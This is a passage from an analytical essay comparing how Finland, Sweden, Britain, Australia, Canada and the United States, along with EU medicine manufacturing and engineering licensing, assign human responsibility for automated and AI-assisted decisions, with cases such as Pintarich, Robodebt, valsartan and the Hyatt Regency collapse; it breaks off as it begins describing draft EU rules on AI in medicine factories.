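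There is little public evidence of how the law has worked in practice. Oikeusrekisterikeskus' *Automated decision-making*, a page by the state's Legal Register Centre, describes automating only the two kinds of case the law allows, and says the time saved goes to customer service and to cases that need consideration. This shows the agency following the prescribed form, but the page gives no error rates. It is unclear whether any official has faced charges over the new duties. Outsiders can read a deployment decision online, but would have to request records of errors.

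A report for the Nordic Council of Ministers described Finland as "far in handling liability issues" for automated decisions, though its research ended in December 2023, when most authorities were still adapting. It also observed that courts in the region have played little part in controlling digital administration and that ombudsmen have taken the lead. This was true in Finland, where an ombudsman and a parliamentary committee forced the reform by insisting on section 118, and nobody prosecuted an official.

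### Sweden's single sentence

Sweden has a similar legal tradition but a much simpler rule. One sentence of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. The sentence does not limit automation to cases without discretion, require a deployment decision, name anybody, or distinguish fixed rules from machine learning.

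The Swedish approach lets an authority automate without documenting approvals, and its wording will not go out of date when the technology changes. General requirements of legality and fair procedure still apply to the result. Finland had less freedom to take this approach because section 118 assumes a human decision-maker. But the Swedish sentence lists the computer alongside officials and does not specify who takes over the responsibility an official would have had. A Swede can challenge a wrong automated decision, as a Finn can, but may find it much harder to identify who approved the rule behind it, because the sentence does not require anyone to have done so.

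## Canada, Britain and Australia: approving a system or attributing its decisions

Britain and Australia fill the gap that Sweden leaves by using attribution clauses, which tie a computer's decisions to an officer or a minister. Canada's federal government adds an earlier step by requiring senior people to approve the riskier systems before launch. Approval gives someone a chance to prevent a bad decision, rather than identifying someone after it has gone wrong, as an attribution clause does.

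### How the clauses work

Under section 2 of Britain's *Social Security Act 1998*, benefit decisions that fall to the Secretary of State may be made by an officer acting under the Secretary of State's authority or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The computer can therefore decide on the minister's behalf, as a civil servant can under the Carltona principle. Where a contractor may make a decision, so may a computer that the contractor is responsible for operating. Parliament has repeatedly added benefits to the section, including universal credit, the main working-age benefit.

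The officer is responsible for the computer's operation, which is narrower than being responsible for the decision. An officer who keeps a badly designed system running as designed has arguably met that responsibility. The section does not require the department to record who the officer is or to tell the claimant.

Counsel, a magazine for barristers, points out that the section presumes human responsibility, and that too little human oversight could still make a decision unlawful. But the Department for Work and Pensions maintains that it does not make automated decisions. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law-reform charity JUSTICE, the department says it automates only rule-based processing steps. JUSTICE found that these steps often caused significant errors, and that secrecy about the algorithms made the errors hard to explain. If an automated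 step produces a wrong figure and an official adopts it, the claimant receives what looks like an ordinary human decision.

Section 495A of the Migration Act, added in 2001, covers visa decisions in Australia. It allows the minister to arrange for computer programs, "under the Minister's control", to do anything the minister may or must do in making a decision under migration law. The minister "is taken to have" made whatever decision the program makes, according to the text reproduced in Migration Alliance's *DIBP administrative decisions by computer* (2014). In 2012 a senator asked what authority there was for SkillSelect, a program for inviting skilled migrants to apply for visas. The immigration department cited section 495A and answered, in Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), that issuing an invitation is one of the minister's powers under migration law, so a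 program may do it.

The British wording refers to someone close to the machine whom the claimant cannot identify. In Australia, every applicant can identify the minister, who has probably never seen the case. Section 495A is less troubling than Finland's rejected plan to make an agency head liable, because it imposes no penalty on the minister.

More than thirty Australian federal acts let computers make decisions. The government lawyers who draft new ones follow the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which requires an act to nominate a natural person, by position or title, as ultimately responsible for the decision. The usual nominees it lists are the minister, a senior official such as the head of the department, or, for a body with its own legal personality, the body itself. Because the list includes such bodies, which are not natural persons, an agency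 could apparently satisfy the rule by naming itself.

Attribution can also interfere with appeals. If the law treats a department's head as having made the computer's decision, and the same act lets that head personally review staff decisions, the head might end up reviewing a decision that is legally his or her own. Under the guidance, agencies should consider this problem.

Attribution has limits. In *Davis* (2023), the High Court of Australia considered the minister's personal power under the Migration Act to replace a tribunal's decision with a more favourable one. The minister had told officials to pass on only requests that they thought showed "unique or exceptional circumstances". According to LSJ, a legal magazine, the court held that officials may not make a decision that the act entrusts exclusively to the minister. Using a program to filter the requests might well be unlawful for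 the same reason, although section 495A's broad wording would give the department an argument that it is not.

Attribution also doesn't make an unlawful rule lawful. In Australia, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the department's head arrange for computers to make decisions. Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful regardless of who had officially made the decisions.

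### The letter nobody had decided to send

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who spoke to both men and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter bearing a Deputy Commissioner's name and agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as a payout figure that included interest.

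Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had never decided to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part.

All three judges in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court appeal, thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. Pintarich still lost, by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much. So nobody had decided to cancel it, and the tax office was not bound by the letter.

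Justice Kerr, who dissented, compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, receives a wrongly typed version and signs it without checking. In his view that official has made a decision, even if not the intended one. He would have asked whether the letter resulted from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see it as a decision. He warned that the expectation of human thought behind every decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

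The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted that, because officials and automated systems now depend so much on each other. He also noted that the bank may have lent money it otherwise would not have lent.

*Pintarich* concerned one power under tax law, and the computer only filled in a letter. The majority also accepted that its account of a decision might not suit every legal question. Even so, the reasoning creates a problem for automated government. Without an attribution clause, a notice that no human has considered may not be a decision, and the agency could disown it after making a mistake in the citizen's favour. An official who approves a machine's output without thinking about it could be in much the same position as Celantano, the officer whose carelessness helped his employer at the taxpayer's expense.

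The best argument for attribution clauses is that they remove the need to find a mental process behind a decision. The law treats someone as the decision-maker whether or not they thought about the case, so the citizen has a decision to rely on or challenge.

### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions or related assessments about clients. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software that follows fixed rules, so it would have covered a program like Robodebt's. It does not cover systems that departments developed or bought before 1 April 2020.

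The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone else the department's head names, is responsible for assessing the system and publishing the result before launch. That official must also ensure that the system is tested for bias, that lawyers are consulted, and that those affected receive explanations and can challenge decisions.

The assessment is a questionnaire, which Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes as it stood in May 2026:

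1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry 55 points and questions about the effects on people 52, while the type of decision carries only 8.
2. It answers 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points.
3. If the safeguards earn at least 80 per cent of their points, the department deducts 15 per cent from the risk score.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels.

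The levels determine who must approve the system and whether a computer may take the final decision. The rules below on both points come from the directive's 2023 text, which the Treasury Board has since amended.

| Level | Score | Likely effects | Approval to operate | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | None required | Computer may decide |
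| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible | None required | Computer may decide |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse | Deputy head, the department's top official | Human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | Human |

The deduction for safeguards can move a system to a lower level. A system with 95 risk points scores 56 per cent, which puts it in Level III. If the department can claim 62 of the 77 safeguard points, the risk score falls to about 81, or 48 per cent, and the system moves to Level II. The department then no longer needs the deputy head's approval or a human to make the final decision, although a wrong decision would hurt the applicant as much as before. The deduction gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards, but it would be safer to keep the approval requirement and relax a different one.

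The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is prudent for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risks it means that a department can lower its score by not knowing how a supplier's algorithm works.

Departments must complete the questionnaire again just before launch, since the finished system may differ from the plan. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The directive also covers systems that only support a human decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department that uses proprietary software must obtain every released version and keep the right to test it, which would make it much easier to find out later which version produced a refusal.

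Compliance is hard to judge from the published assessments because they don't include systems that departments never assessed. An outsider would need an independent list of systems to compare with the assessments. The office that maintains the questionnaire also oversees compliance. Non-compliance can lead to consequences for institutions and individuals, but the directive leaves the choice of measure to the Treasury Board.

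### Australia's owners, and a computer's "state of mind"

Australia's federal standard, updated in December 2025, gives each AI use an owner but, unlike Canada's directive, does not make approval depend on rank. The accountable official, who may be the chair of a committee, must notify the Digital Transformation Agency when their agency decides to deploy a high-risk use. Under the standard, this notification is not intended to prevent the deployment. Agencies also send the Digital Transformation Agency their registers every six months, which at least lets an outside body see who owns each use.

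Owners of high-risk uses must themselves be able to identify and manage the risks, while other owners may rely on colleagues' expertise. The Digital Transformation Agency's separate guidance, *Accountability*, suggests that agencies consider whether the decision-maker can override the AI, how to record that person's reasoning, and how to test later changes. These are good suggestions, but agencies need only consider them.

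Australia's aged care system shows why the power to override matters. In November 2025 the government made a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory for deciding how much support an older person qualifies for. Human assessors collected the information, and the program classified each person. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who sought reassessment because their health had worsened received a lower classification, and that assessors could not override it. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time a Senate inquiry examined the tool. The Senate passed a private member's bill to restore the assessors' judgement, but as of July 2026 the lower house had not passed it.

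The government was meanwhile proposing to automate more judgement in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled Australians' support. Justice and Equity Centre's *NDIS 'Future Generations' Bill* (2026) describes the bill, which was introduced in May. iTnews reported in July that the bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", defined to cover exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. *Pintarich* was decided on the absence of a human mental process, and this definition would let a computer supply the equivalent.

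Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill lacked adequate safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review. Parliament has since passed the reforms, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026). In May 2026, by contrast, New Zealand announced a law that widens automation in welfare but, by the minister's account, only for straightforward decisions that need no discretion (New Zealand Government, *Improving welfare system efficiency*, 2026).

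Australia still has no general statute on automated decisions, although the Robodebt royal commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider one. On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, which The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* describes as a mandatory framework with transparency, human oversight and rights of review. A news report on Chaney's website (2026) predicts that the government will not support the bill, because the Attorney-General's Department is preparing its own framework. A narrower duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies begins on 10 December 2026, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

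### Signing each decision or signing for the system

An official who signs individual decisions can know the applicant. An aged-care assessor who visits someone at home may notice that she no longer cooks, which the form may have no box for. But the assessor usually cannot know how the software weighted the answers, or whether it makes the same mistake in other cases. Someone who approves a system has error rates for thousands of cases but no direct knowledge of any applicant.

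This difference determines which mistakes each of them catches. Suppose a benefits program wrongly refuses everyone with two part-time jobs, and one applicant in 200 has two. A caseworker who handles 20 files a day will see such a case about once a fortnight, and may think each one is unusual. Someone who tests the program on 10,000 old files will see about 50 together and can correct the rule for everyone. But testers find only the problems they think to look for. The caseworker might be the first to learn that the program cannot handle a new kind of employment contract.

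Signing each decision preserves discretion only if the official is free to depart from the machine's answer, which the aged-care assessors were not. Officials who have that freedom can still lose the ability to use it. The WA Government's *Privacy and accountability in automated decision making*, a guide to Western Australia's new privacy rules, lists the de-skilling of decision-makers among the risks of relying too much on automation. Under system-level sign-off, the people who write the rules exercise most of the discretion in advance. This is fine for adding up income but risky for deciding whether someone made "reasonable efforts", one of the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's examples of a judgement, because the system may apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual consideration.

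Discretion has drawbacks too. Hogan-Doran, in *Computer says "no"*, argues that automation can make decisions more accurate and consistent and reduce the risk of bad faith. A caseworker who dislikes an applicant can use discretion to refuse them, and the applicant may find this motive harder to prove than a fault in a published rule.

When a person has signed the decision, a citizen can ask for that person's reasons, though *Pintarich* shows that the official's evidence may help the agency instead. When only the system has a signatory, the citizen needs to challenge the rule as well as the result, which is difficult for anyone who has not heard of the system. The Federal Court of Australia's *iDecide* warns that ordinary citizens and their advisers may not know that automated systems affect decisions about them. Publishing assessments, as Canada requires, helps, but individual appeals are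 still a slow way to correct a system. Each of the 834 aged-care reviews concerned one person's classification, and winning one would not have changed the tool for the next applicant.

A system-level signature means less once the system changes, and a caseworker who signs individual decisions may not know that a supplier has updated the model. After a significant modification, Canada requires a fresh assessment, Australia expects system owners to re-validate their existing assessments, and Finland may require a new deployment decision. An attribution clause does not address this problem, because the minister remains the legal decision-maker however much the program changes. The signatory for a system should therefore approve a specified version, and the approval should lapse when that version changes substantially.

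### Where each belongs, and how to combine them

Sign-off on individual decisions works best when decisions are few, serious and hard to reverse, and when the official can discover facts missing from the data. Removing a child from a family is one example. A mistake would do enough harm to justify the official's time, and the parents are entitled to question a person who considered their circumstances.

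System-level sign-off suits large numbers of simple decisions, such as raising everyone's pension by the same percentage, because approving each payment separately reveals nothing new. One signatory with a week to examine the calculation and the test results can prevent more errors than a hundred officials who glance at each letter, and a correction to the system reaches everyone at once.

For decisions that are both numerous and serious, such as those about disability support, the strongest arrangement is probably Canada's at Level III, where a senior official approves the system and a human still makes each final decision. The two signatories know different things, so each can catch mistakes that the other would miss. An attribution clause can be added so that the agency cannot disown a decision that one of them failed to think about.

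Combining the two approaches risks each signatory relying on the other. The caseworker may assume that a system approved by the deputy head must be right, while the deputy head assumes that caseworkers will catch its errors. Robodebt's ministers and secretaries similarly trusted one another's signatures. One remedy is to count how often caseworkers override the system and send the figures, with the caseworkers' reasons, to whoever approved it. A sudden rise would suggest a fault and should require a new approval. A rate close to zero could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking, so the approver should have someone decide a sample of cases without seeing the system's answers and compare the results.

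## United States: officials who must repay wrong payments

In the United States, a federal agency normally cannot pay anyone until one of its employees, called a certifying officer, signs for the payment. If the payment is illegal or wrong, the officer owes the government the money. The Canadian and Australian officials who approve automated systems face no comparable liability. Computers now calculate many of the payments, so the certifying officer is the closest existing model of a signatory who is financially liable for a government's mass decisions.

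### What the officer answers for

Under section 3528 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, an officer who certifies a voucher, the document requesting payment, is responsible for the information in it and in the supporting records, for the arithmetic, and for whether the payment is a lawful use of the fund it comes from. The officer must repay any payment that a law prohibited, that the fund did not legally owe, or that was wrong because the certificate was inaccurate or misleading.

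An officer becomes liable automatically when a wrong payment goes out, even if the officer was not careless, according to *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), the legal manual of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Fault matters only later, when someone decides whether to excuse the officer. Orders from a superior are no defence. In a 1996 case, an official at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission wanted a travel advance for a witness and promised in writing to repay it himself if it proved improper. The district director ordered the payment, and an employee named Guthrie made it. GAO held that Guthrie owed the money despite the order and the promise.

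Other people whose mistakes lead to a wrong payment usually do not have to repay it. In 2000 GAO ruled that the Defense Department could not make staff who supply payment data liable by regulation, because only Congress can impose that kind of liability. Congress gave the department that power two years later. An American agency that wanted to make a signatory financially liable for its AI would probably need an act of Congress too.

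### Where the rule came from

The rule dates from a time when officials held public money in cash. In 1845 the Supreme Court upheld an official's liability for stolen money even though he was not at fault, reasoning that a more lenient rule would let dishonest officials stage their own robberies.

Before 1912 the same person often prepared, examined and paid a voucher. Congress then separated examination from payment. In 1933 an order by President Roosevelt moved most civilian payments to the Treasury but left the agencies to certify them, and made the certifying official accountable for a bad certificate. According to JFMIP's *Assuring Accurate and Legal Payments*, a study that four central agencies sponsored around 1980, the order caused confusion about who was responsible for what. In 1940 the Comptroller General, the head of the audit office, recommended holding liable the officials in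 the best position to know the facts. Congress followed this advice in the Certifying Officers Act of 1941.

### Relief, and the right to ask first

The 1941 act also gave officers two protections. One is relief, a decision that an officer need not repay. Before the act, an officer who wanted relief usually had to persuade Congress to pass a private law. Now the Comptroller General may grant it if the officer relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth by reasonable diligence. The Comptroller General may also grant it if the officer acted in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received value for its money.

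The other protection is a right to ask the Comptroller General for a ruling before signing. The statute gives this right to the officer as well as to the agency's head, and the ruling is a legal answer from outside the agency. A British accounting officer who objects to a payment gets an instruction from a minister, who may want the scheme to go ahead. A right like the American one would have been useful to Tenille Collins, the Australian official who had early doubts about Robodebt.

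These protections have become less certain. In 1991 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the Comptroller General could not excuse certifying and disbursing officers without violating the separation of powers. U.S. Treasury's *The Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel Opinion*, a training sheet, therefore tells officers to request relief through their own agency's procedures. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2019), for example, has its own procedure for relief and advance decisions. GAO, the Comptroller General's office, has continued to claim the power. In *Mr. Jeffrey Elmore--Request for Relief of Financial Liability* (2007), GAO held that it could consider a defence certifying officer's request, but denied it.

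If an agency decides on relief itself, the people who pressed an officer to make a payment may also have a say in whether the officer must repay it. That could make the officer more willing to comply.

### Signing for a computer's payments

The 1941 act put liability on the person who knew the facts, but after payments were computerized, the liable officers often no longer knew them. GAO's *New Methods Needed for Checking Payments Made by Computers* (1977) reported that officers often could not examine the documents that had once shown whether a payment was proper.

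JFMIP then studied 36 payment systems and concluded that certifying was frequently "just a rubber-stamp process". The government had over 14,000 certifying officers, many of them junior. In one agency, a records examiner on a low clerical grade certified 1.2 million payments a month, worth $350 million, by checking that two computer-generated totals agreed. The examiner did not know that signing meant vouching for the legality of the payments or taking on any personal liability. An officer elsewhere spent at most 15 minutes a day on certification.

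It proposed that each agency appoint a system assurance officer for every payment system. The officer would collect regular assurances from the people who designed, changed and operated the system, and tell the certifying officers whether they could rely on it. If the system failed, the assurance officer would personally certify its payments until someone fixed it. Staff whose negligence caused wrong payments would face discipline, up to dismissal, but would not have to repay the money.

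The audit office worked out its own test for when an officer may rely on a computer. In 1989 the Treasury wanted software to correct the postal codes on government cheques. This would save millions of dollars a year but occasionally send a cheque to the wrong address. GAO's *B-234828* (1989) allowed it and set out what an officer would need to show to obtain relief:

- The evidence that payments are accurate and legal must concern the system, since nobody can check each payment.
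- Officers must receive information showing that the system works properly.
- The agency must review the system at least once a year, and check major changes in between.

The Treasury had also proposed to protect its officers from liability by agreement with the agencies for which it made payments. GAO answered that such an agreement would be void because statute imposed the liability. GAO's later letter, *Payment Processing*, added that officers must know enough about an automated system to be sure they can rely on it.

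GAO's *Comments on NSF Employee's Indebtedness Waiver* (1994) applies the test to a payment by the National Science Foundation (NSF). A programme officer had entered the wrong contractor code, so the payment system sent $115,691 to the Aerospace Research Corporation instead of the Aerospace Corporation. The certifying officer had checked only that the amounts matched. He handled between 3,000 and 4,000 payments a month, and spending five minutes on the papers behind each one would have taken about 290 hours a month, or nearly two full-time jobs. GAO relieved him of liability because it thought such checks an undue burden. The firm that received the money went bankrupt, and the government had still not recovered it.

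So nobody paid for the mistake, including the person who made it. But the request for relief required the NSF to explain exactly how the error had happened, and by then it had told its voucher examiners to compare each contractor's name and address with the voucher.

### Signing on the strength of a sample

An officer with too many payments to check individually can check a random sample instead, but the audit office rejected this in 1963. GAO's *Certification of monthly provisional vouchers concerning cost-type contractors* (1974) quotes its reasoning that certifying a batch while knowing that some unidentified payments in it are wrong violates "the spirit and intent, if not the letter" of the law.

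In 1964, the U.S. Congress allowed agencies to check vouchers under $100 by sampling (*Public Law 88-521*). An officer who follows the agency's sampling procedure in good faith is not liable for a wrong payment on a voucher that the procedure left unexamined, as long as the officer and the agency try to recover the money. The U.S. Code's *Audits by agencies* preserves this protection and lets the Comptroller General set the dollar limit, which GAO set at $2,500 in 2003.

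How much a clean sample proves is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an officer examines *n* vouchers, chosen at random from a large batch, and finds no errors. If a proportion *p* of the batch is wrong, the chance of drawing *n* correct vouchers in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 per cent upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

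Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 300 clean vouchers, the limit is therefore about 1 per cent. In a batch of 100,000, that is a limit of about 1,000 wrong payments, though there may be none. Reducing the limit to 100 wrong payments takes 3,000 clean vouchers, and reducing it to ten takes about 26,000, a quarter of the batch. If the officer finds one error among the original 300, the limit rises to about 1,600.

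For small payments this may be good enough. A thousand wrong vouchers of under $100 cost the government less than $100,000, and it can ask for the money back. But if the batch consisted of disability benefit decisions, up to 1,000 people might have lost their income, and the officer would not know which ones.

A random sample can also miss an error that affects a small group. If a program wrongly refuses the one applicant in 200 who has two part-time jobs, a sample of 300 has about a 22 per cent chance of including no such applicant, although the program would wrongly refuse 500 people in a batch of 100,000. The remedy is to sample riskier groups more heavily, as GAO asked in *GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling* when a federal agency wanted to sample its utility bills.

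Examiners will not find an error they do not recognise as one, however many cases they sample. If Australian officials had checked 300 Robodebt debts against their department's rules, all 300 might have passed, because the software correctly calculated the debts under an unlawful rule.

### What liability achieves

It is unclear how often certifying officers have had to repay. The audit office refused Elmore relief because he had not acted in good faith when he certified four improper payments. *Certifying Officer Legislation Training for Purchase Card Payments*, a training course, appears to describe the same case and puts the amount the officer owed at $403. By comparison, federal agencies estimated their improper payments at about $162 billion for the 2024 fiscal year, a figure that includes underpayments and payments with inadequate records. Liability normally lapses after three years,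 except for fraud or crime, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Statute of Limitations and Amounts to Repay*. Officers could never repay more than a tiny part of the losses from their savings, so liability is worth having only if it changes what people do before they sign.

Personal liability probably makes signatures more careful where officers can read the papers behind a payment. JFMIP found that officers in mostly manual systems had some training and knew their responsibilities better, and that the threat of liability gave a degree of control. In automated systems, liability seems mainly to produce paperwork, some of it useful. An officer who may need relief from liability has a personal reason to ask for the annual review of the system. But a junior clerk can only ask for this review, not order it, and has a weaker case for relief without it.

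There is less evidence on refusals. Under section 3528, an officer who approves a wrong payment may owe the money, so an officer whose superiors press for an unlawful payment can cite personal liability as a reason to refuse. An officer pressed to stop a lawful pension cannot use that argument, because section 3528 imposes no liability for wrongly withholding one.

This matters more as the government focuses on stopping payments. In March 2025 the president ordered the Treasury to expand the checks it makes before releasing money, and the department already uses machine learning to look for cheque fraud. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which revises the audit office's general rules on preventing error and fraud, applies from the 2026 fiscal year.

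If an AI check flags a payment as suspicious and an officer wrongly approves it anyway, the officer will find it hard to claim reasonable diligence with the warning on file. An officer who blocks the payment loses nothing, even if the payee was honest. Liability would then give officers a financial motive to follow the AI, on top of any automation bias.

A government that copied this model for AI decisions should therefore sample refusals as thoroughly as approvals, and reopen every similar case when it finds an error. It should also put the liability on someone like the system assurance officer, who would have the authority to get the system tested and corrected, instead of on a clerk comparing two totals.

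## Medicines and buildings: the professional who certifies a batch or a design

Europe's medicine factories already employ someone much like the system assurance officer that JFMIP wanted for American payments. Nobody in the European Union may sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person (QP) has certified it, and a QP has training and authority that the clerk comparing two totals lacked. Engineers take on similar responsibility when they seal a building's design. In both professions, the signatory is responsible for work done mostly by other people, and now sometimes by AI.

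### What a Qualified Person signs for

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires every medicine manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person (QP) permanently available. A QP normally needs a four-year degree in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or medicine, followed by two years' experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. New EU legislation will replace the directive, and Neary, an official of the Irish medicines regulator, expects it to apply from 2028 (*General Regulatory Update*, 2026).

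For each batch, the Qualified Person (QP) certifies in a register that the manufacturer made and checked it as the law and the marketing authorisation require. The marketing authorisation, which is the regulator's permission to sell the medicine, sets out how the company must make it and which tests it must pass. The register stays available to inspectors for at least five years.

One person could not watch every step of a medicine's manufacture, since the active substance may come from one continent and the finished tablet from another. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the EU manufacturing rules on certification, therefore requires the Qualified Person (QP) to ensure only three things personally: that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certificate is entered in the register.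 The QP is also responsible for 21 further points, including factory audits, test results and investigations of anything that went wrong, but may delegate the work on them.

A QP therefore takes most of what he or she certifies on trust, but Annex 16 sets conditions. The QP must have continuing assurance that the company's quality system is reliable, and must be able to see the documents behind an outside auditor's report. QPs at different sites may share responsibility for a batch only under a written agreement, and each must know in detail the steps he or she answers for.

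At a meeting in Dublin in May 2026, QPs asked how far they could rely on the systems of a factory that still had its licence but had serious unresolved problems. O'Sullivan (2026), an Irish inspector, replied in *Question & Answers* that each case would differ. He suggested regular meetings with the factory, closer review of each batch's documents and perhaps placing someone in the plant. The QP has to check more personally when the evidence about the factory's systems is worse.

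A QP can stop a batch by not signing, without having to persuade anyone else to halt it. Until the QP certifies it, the batch must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine, and the company must have safeguards to keep it out of saleable stock.

The QP's independence is weaker. Most QPs work for the manufacturer whose batches they certify, and the directive even lets a suitably qualified licence-holder act as their own QP. But the manufacturer must give the QP the means to do the job and must inform the regulator immediately if it replaces one unexpectedly. An employer that dismissed a QP for refusing to sign could therefore expect questions from the regulator.

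Pressure is more likely to work in less clear cases. The QP may still certify a batch that departs unexpectedly from the approved process, provided it meets the registered specifications and a risk assessment finds the likely effect negligible. Someone has to decide what counts as negligible, possibly while a hospital is waiting for the medicine.

The directive leaves most penalties to the member states. They must enforce a QP's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and they may suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin.

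### Valsartan: accurate certificates for contaminated tablets

In July 2018 European regulators began recalling medicines that contained valsartan, a drug for high blood pressure. Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that supplied the active substance to many manufacturers, had found that its valsartan contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Huahai had changed its process several years earlier. In the new process, sodium nitrite, added to destroy a leftover reagent, could react with traces of a chemical from the solvent to form NDMA.

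QPs had been certifying the tablets throughout. The specification did not require laboratories to test for NDMA, and the routine tests could not detect it. The batches met their specification, so the certificates were accurate. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) later estimated that if 100,000 patients took the highest dose of the worst-affected product every day for six years, there would be about 22 extra cases of cancer over their lifetimes.

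It is unclear whether any regulator disciplined a QP over valsartan, and hard to see on what grounds one could have. Annex 16 makes the QP responsible for ensuring that every change to the process has been evaluated, and American inspectors faulted Huahai for failing to consider which impurities its change might create. But regulators had not anticipated NDMA either, and a European QP who read the whole file would have found nothing wrong with the batch.

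The certificates and batch records were still useful after the discovery, because manufacturers could trace which products contained Huahai's valsartan and leave others on sale. In 2019 EMA asked companies to check their other medicines for nitrosamines, the family of chemicals that includes NDMA. The QPs' signatures could not have exposed the gap in the specification, but once someone had found it, regulators could use the system of specifications to close it for everybody.

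### The engineer's seal

American states license engineers, and building authorities generally require a licensed engineer's seal on structural plans before construction begins. The seal is a stamp, now often electronic, that shows the engineer's name and licence number. Engineers may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge".

NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), training material on the website of North Carolina's transport department, explains what that means under the state's rule. The engineer must have direct control and full professional knowledge of the work, be able to answer questions about the decisions in it, and have the authority to change or reject it while others are still doing it. This is stricter than the requirement for a QP, who may rely on records to certify a batch that strangers made.

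The rule also applies to work done abroad. According to FBPE, Florida's engineering board, a firm may send drafting or analysis overseas, but a Florida engineer must oversee, review and seal the result.

Engineers sometimes rubber-stamp work. PDH-Pro, a company that sells training to engineers, reports in *Engineering Ethics in Texas* that one of the most frequent violations in the state is sealing work the engineer neither prepared nor directly supervised. Employers or clients sometimes press engineers to do this. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Sealing Misconduct*, an engineer also commits misconduct by leaving an electronic seal where others can use it without permission for the particular job.

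Other cases involve false claims about who was in charge. In January 2026 Oklahoma's engineering board concluded that a firm had wrongly told clients and permit authorities that its plans were produced under lawful responsible charge. An engineer who had left the firm in 2023 told the board that the plans were not his work and that he had not authorised them. Every seal and every claim of responsible charge identifies an individual, so a board can ask that person whether the work was theirs.

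### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways, one directly above the other, fell on a crowded dance in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people.

In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one. Each walkway rested on its own nuts, so the nuts under the fourth-floor walkway held up only that walkway. The steel fabricator proposed two sets of shorter rods instead, because the long ones would have needed a screw thread along much of their length. One set would hold the fourth-floor walkway to the ceiling, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. This doubled the load on the nuts under the fourth-floor walkway.

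Jack Gillum, the engineer of record, had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan managed the project under him. Their firm stamped the fabricator's drawings, which showed the new arrangement, as reviewed, but nobody at the firm calculated whether the connection would hold. Federal investigators later found that it could bear only about 30 per cent of the load that the city's building code required. Even the original version would have borne about 60 per cent.

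Prosecutors brought no criminal charges. In 1985 a Missouri administrative judge found the engineers grossly negligent, and the state board then revoked their Missouri licences and their firm's authority to practise there. The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, but an appeal court rejected this in 1988 and upheld the revocations.

In Kansas City, the seal did not make anyone do a calculation that an engineering student could do, but it did prevent the engineers from passing the blame to the fabricator. No such rule stopped Robodebt's two departments from each leaving the legal questions partly to the other. The Kansas City engineers had a standard, a way to test against it and the power to reject the change, but did not use them. The QPs who certified valsartan did use theirs, but the standard was faulty.

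### The draft rules on AI in medicine factories

In July 2025 European regulators published draft rules on AI in medicine manufacturing. *Annex 22*, the version from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, covers uses in which AI directly affects patient safety, product quality or data reliability. It allows only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. Large language models usually vary their answers, so under the draft companies should not use them for these critical tasks.

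A model that does qualify would go through something like the testing of a new medicine:
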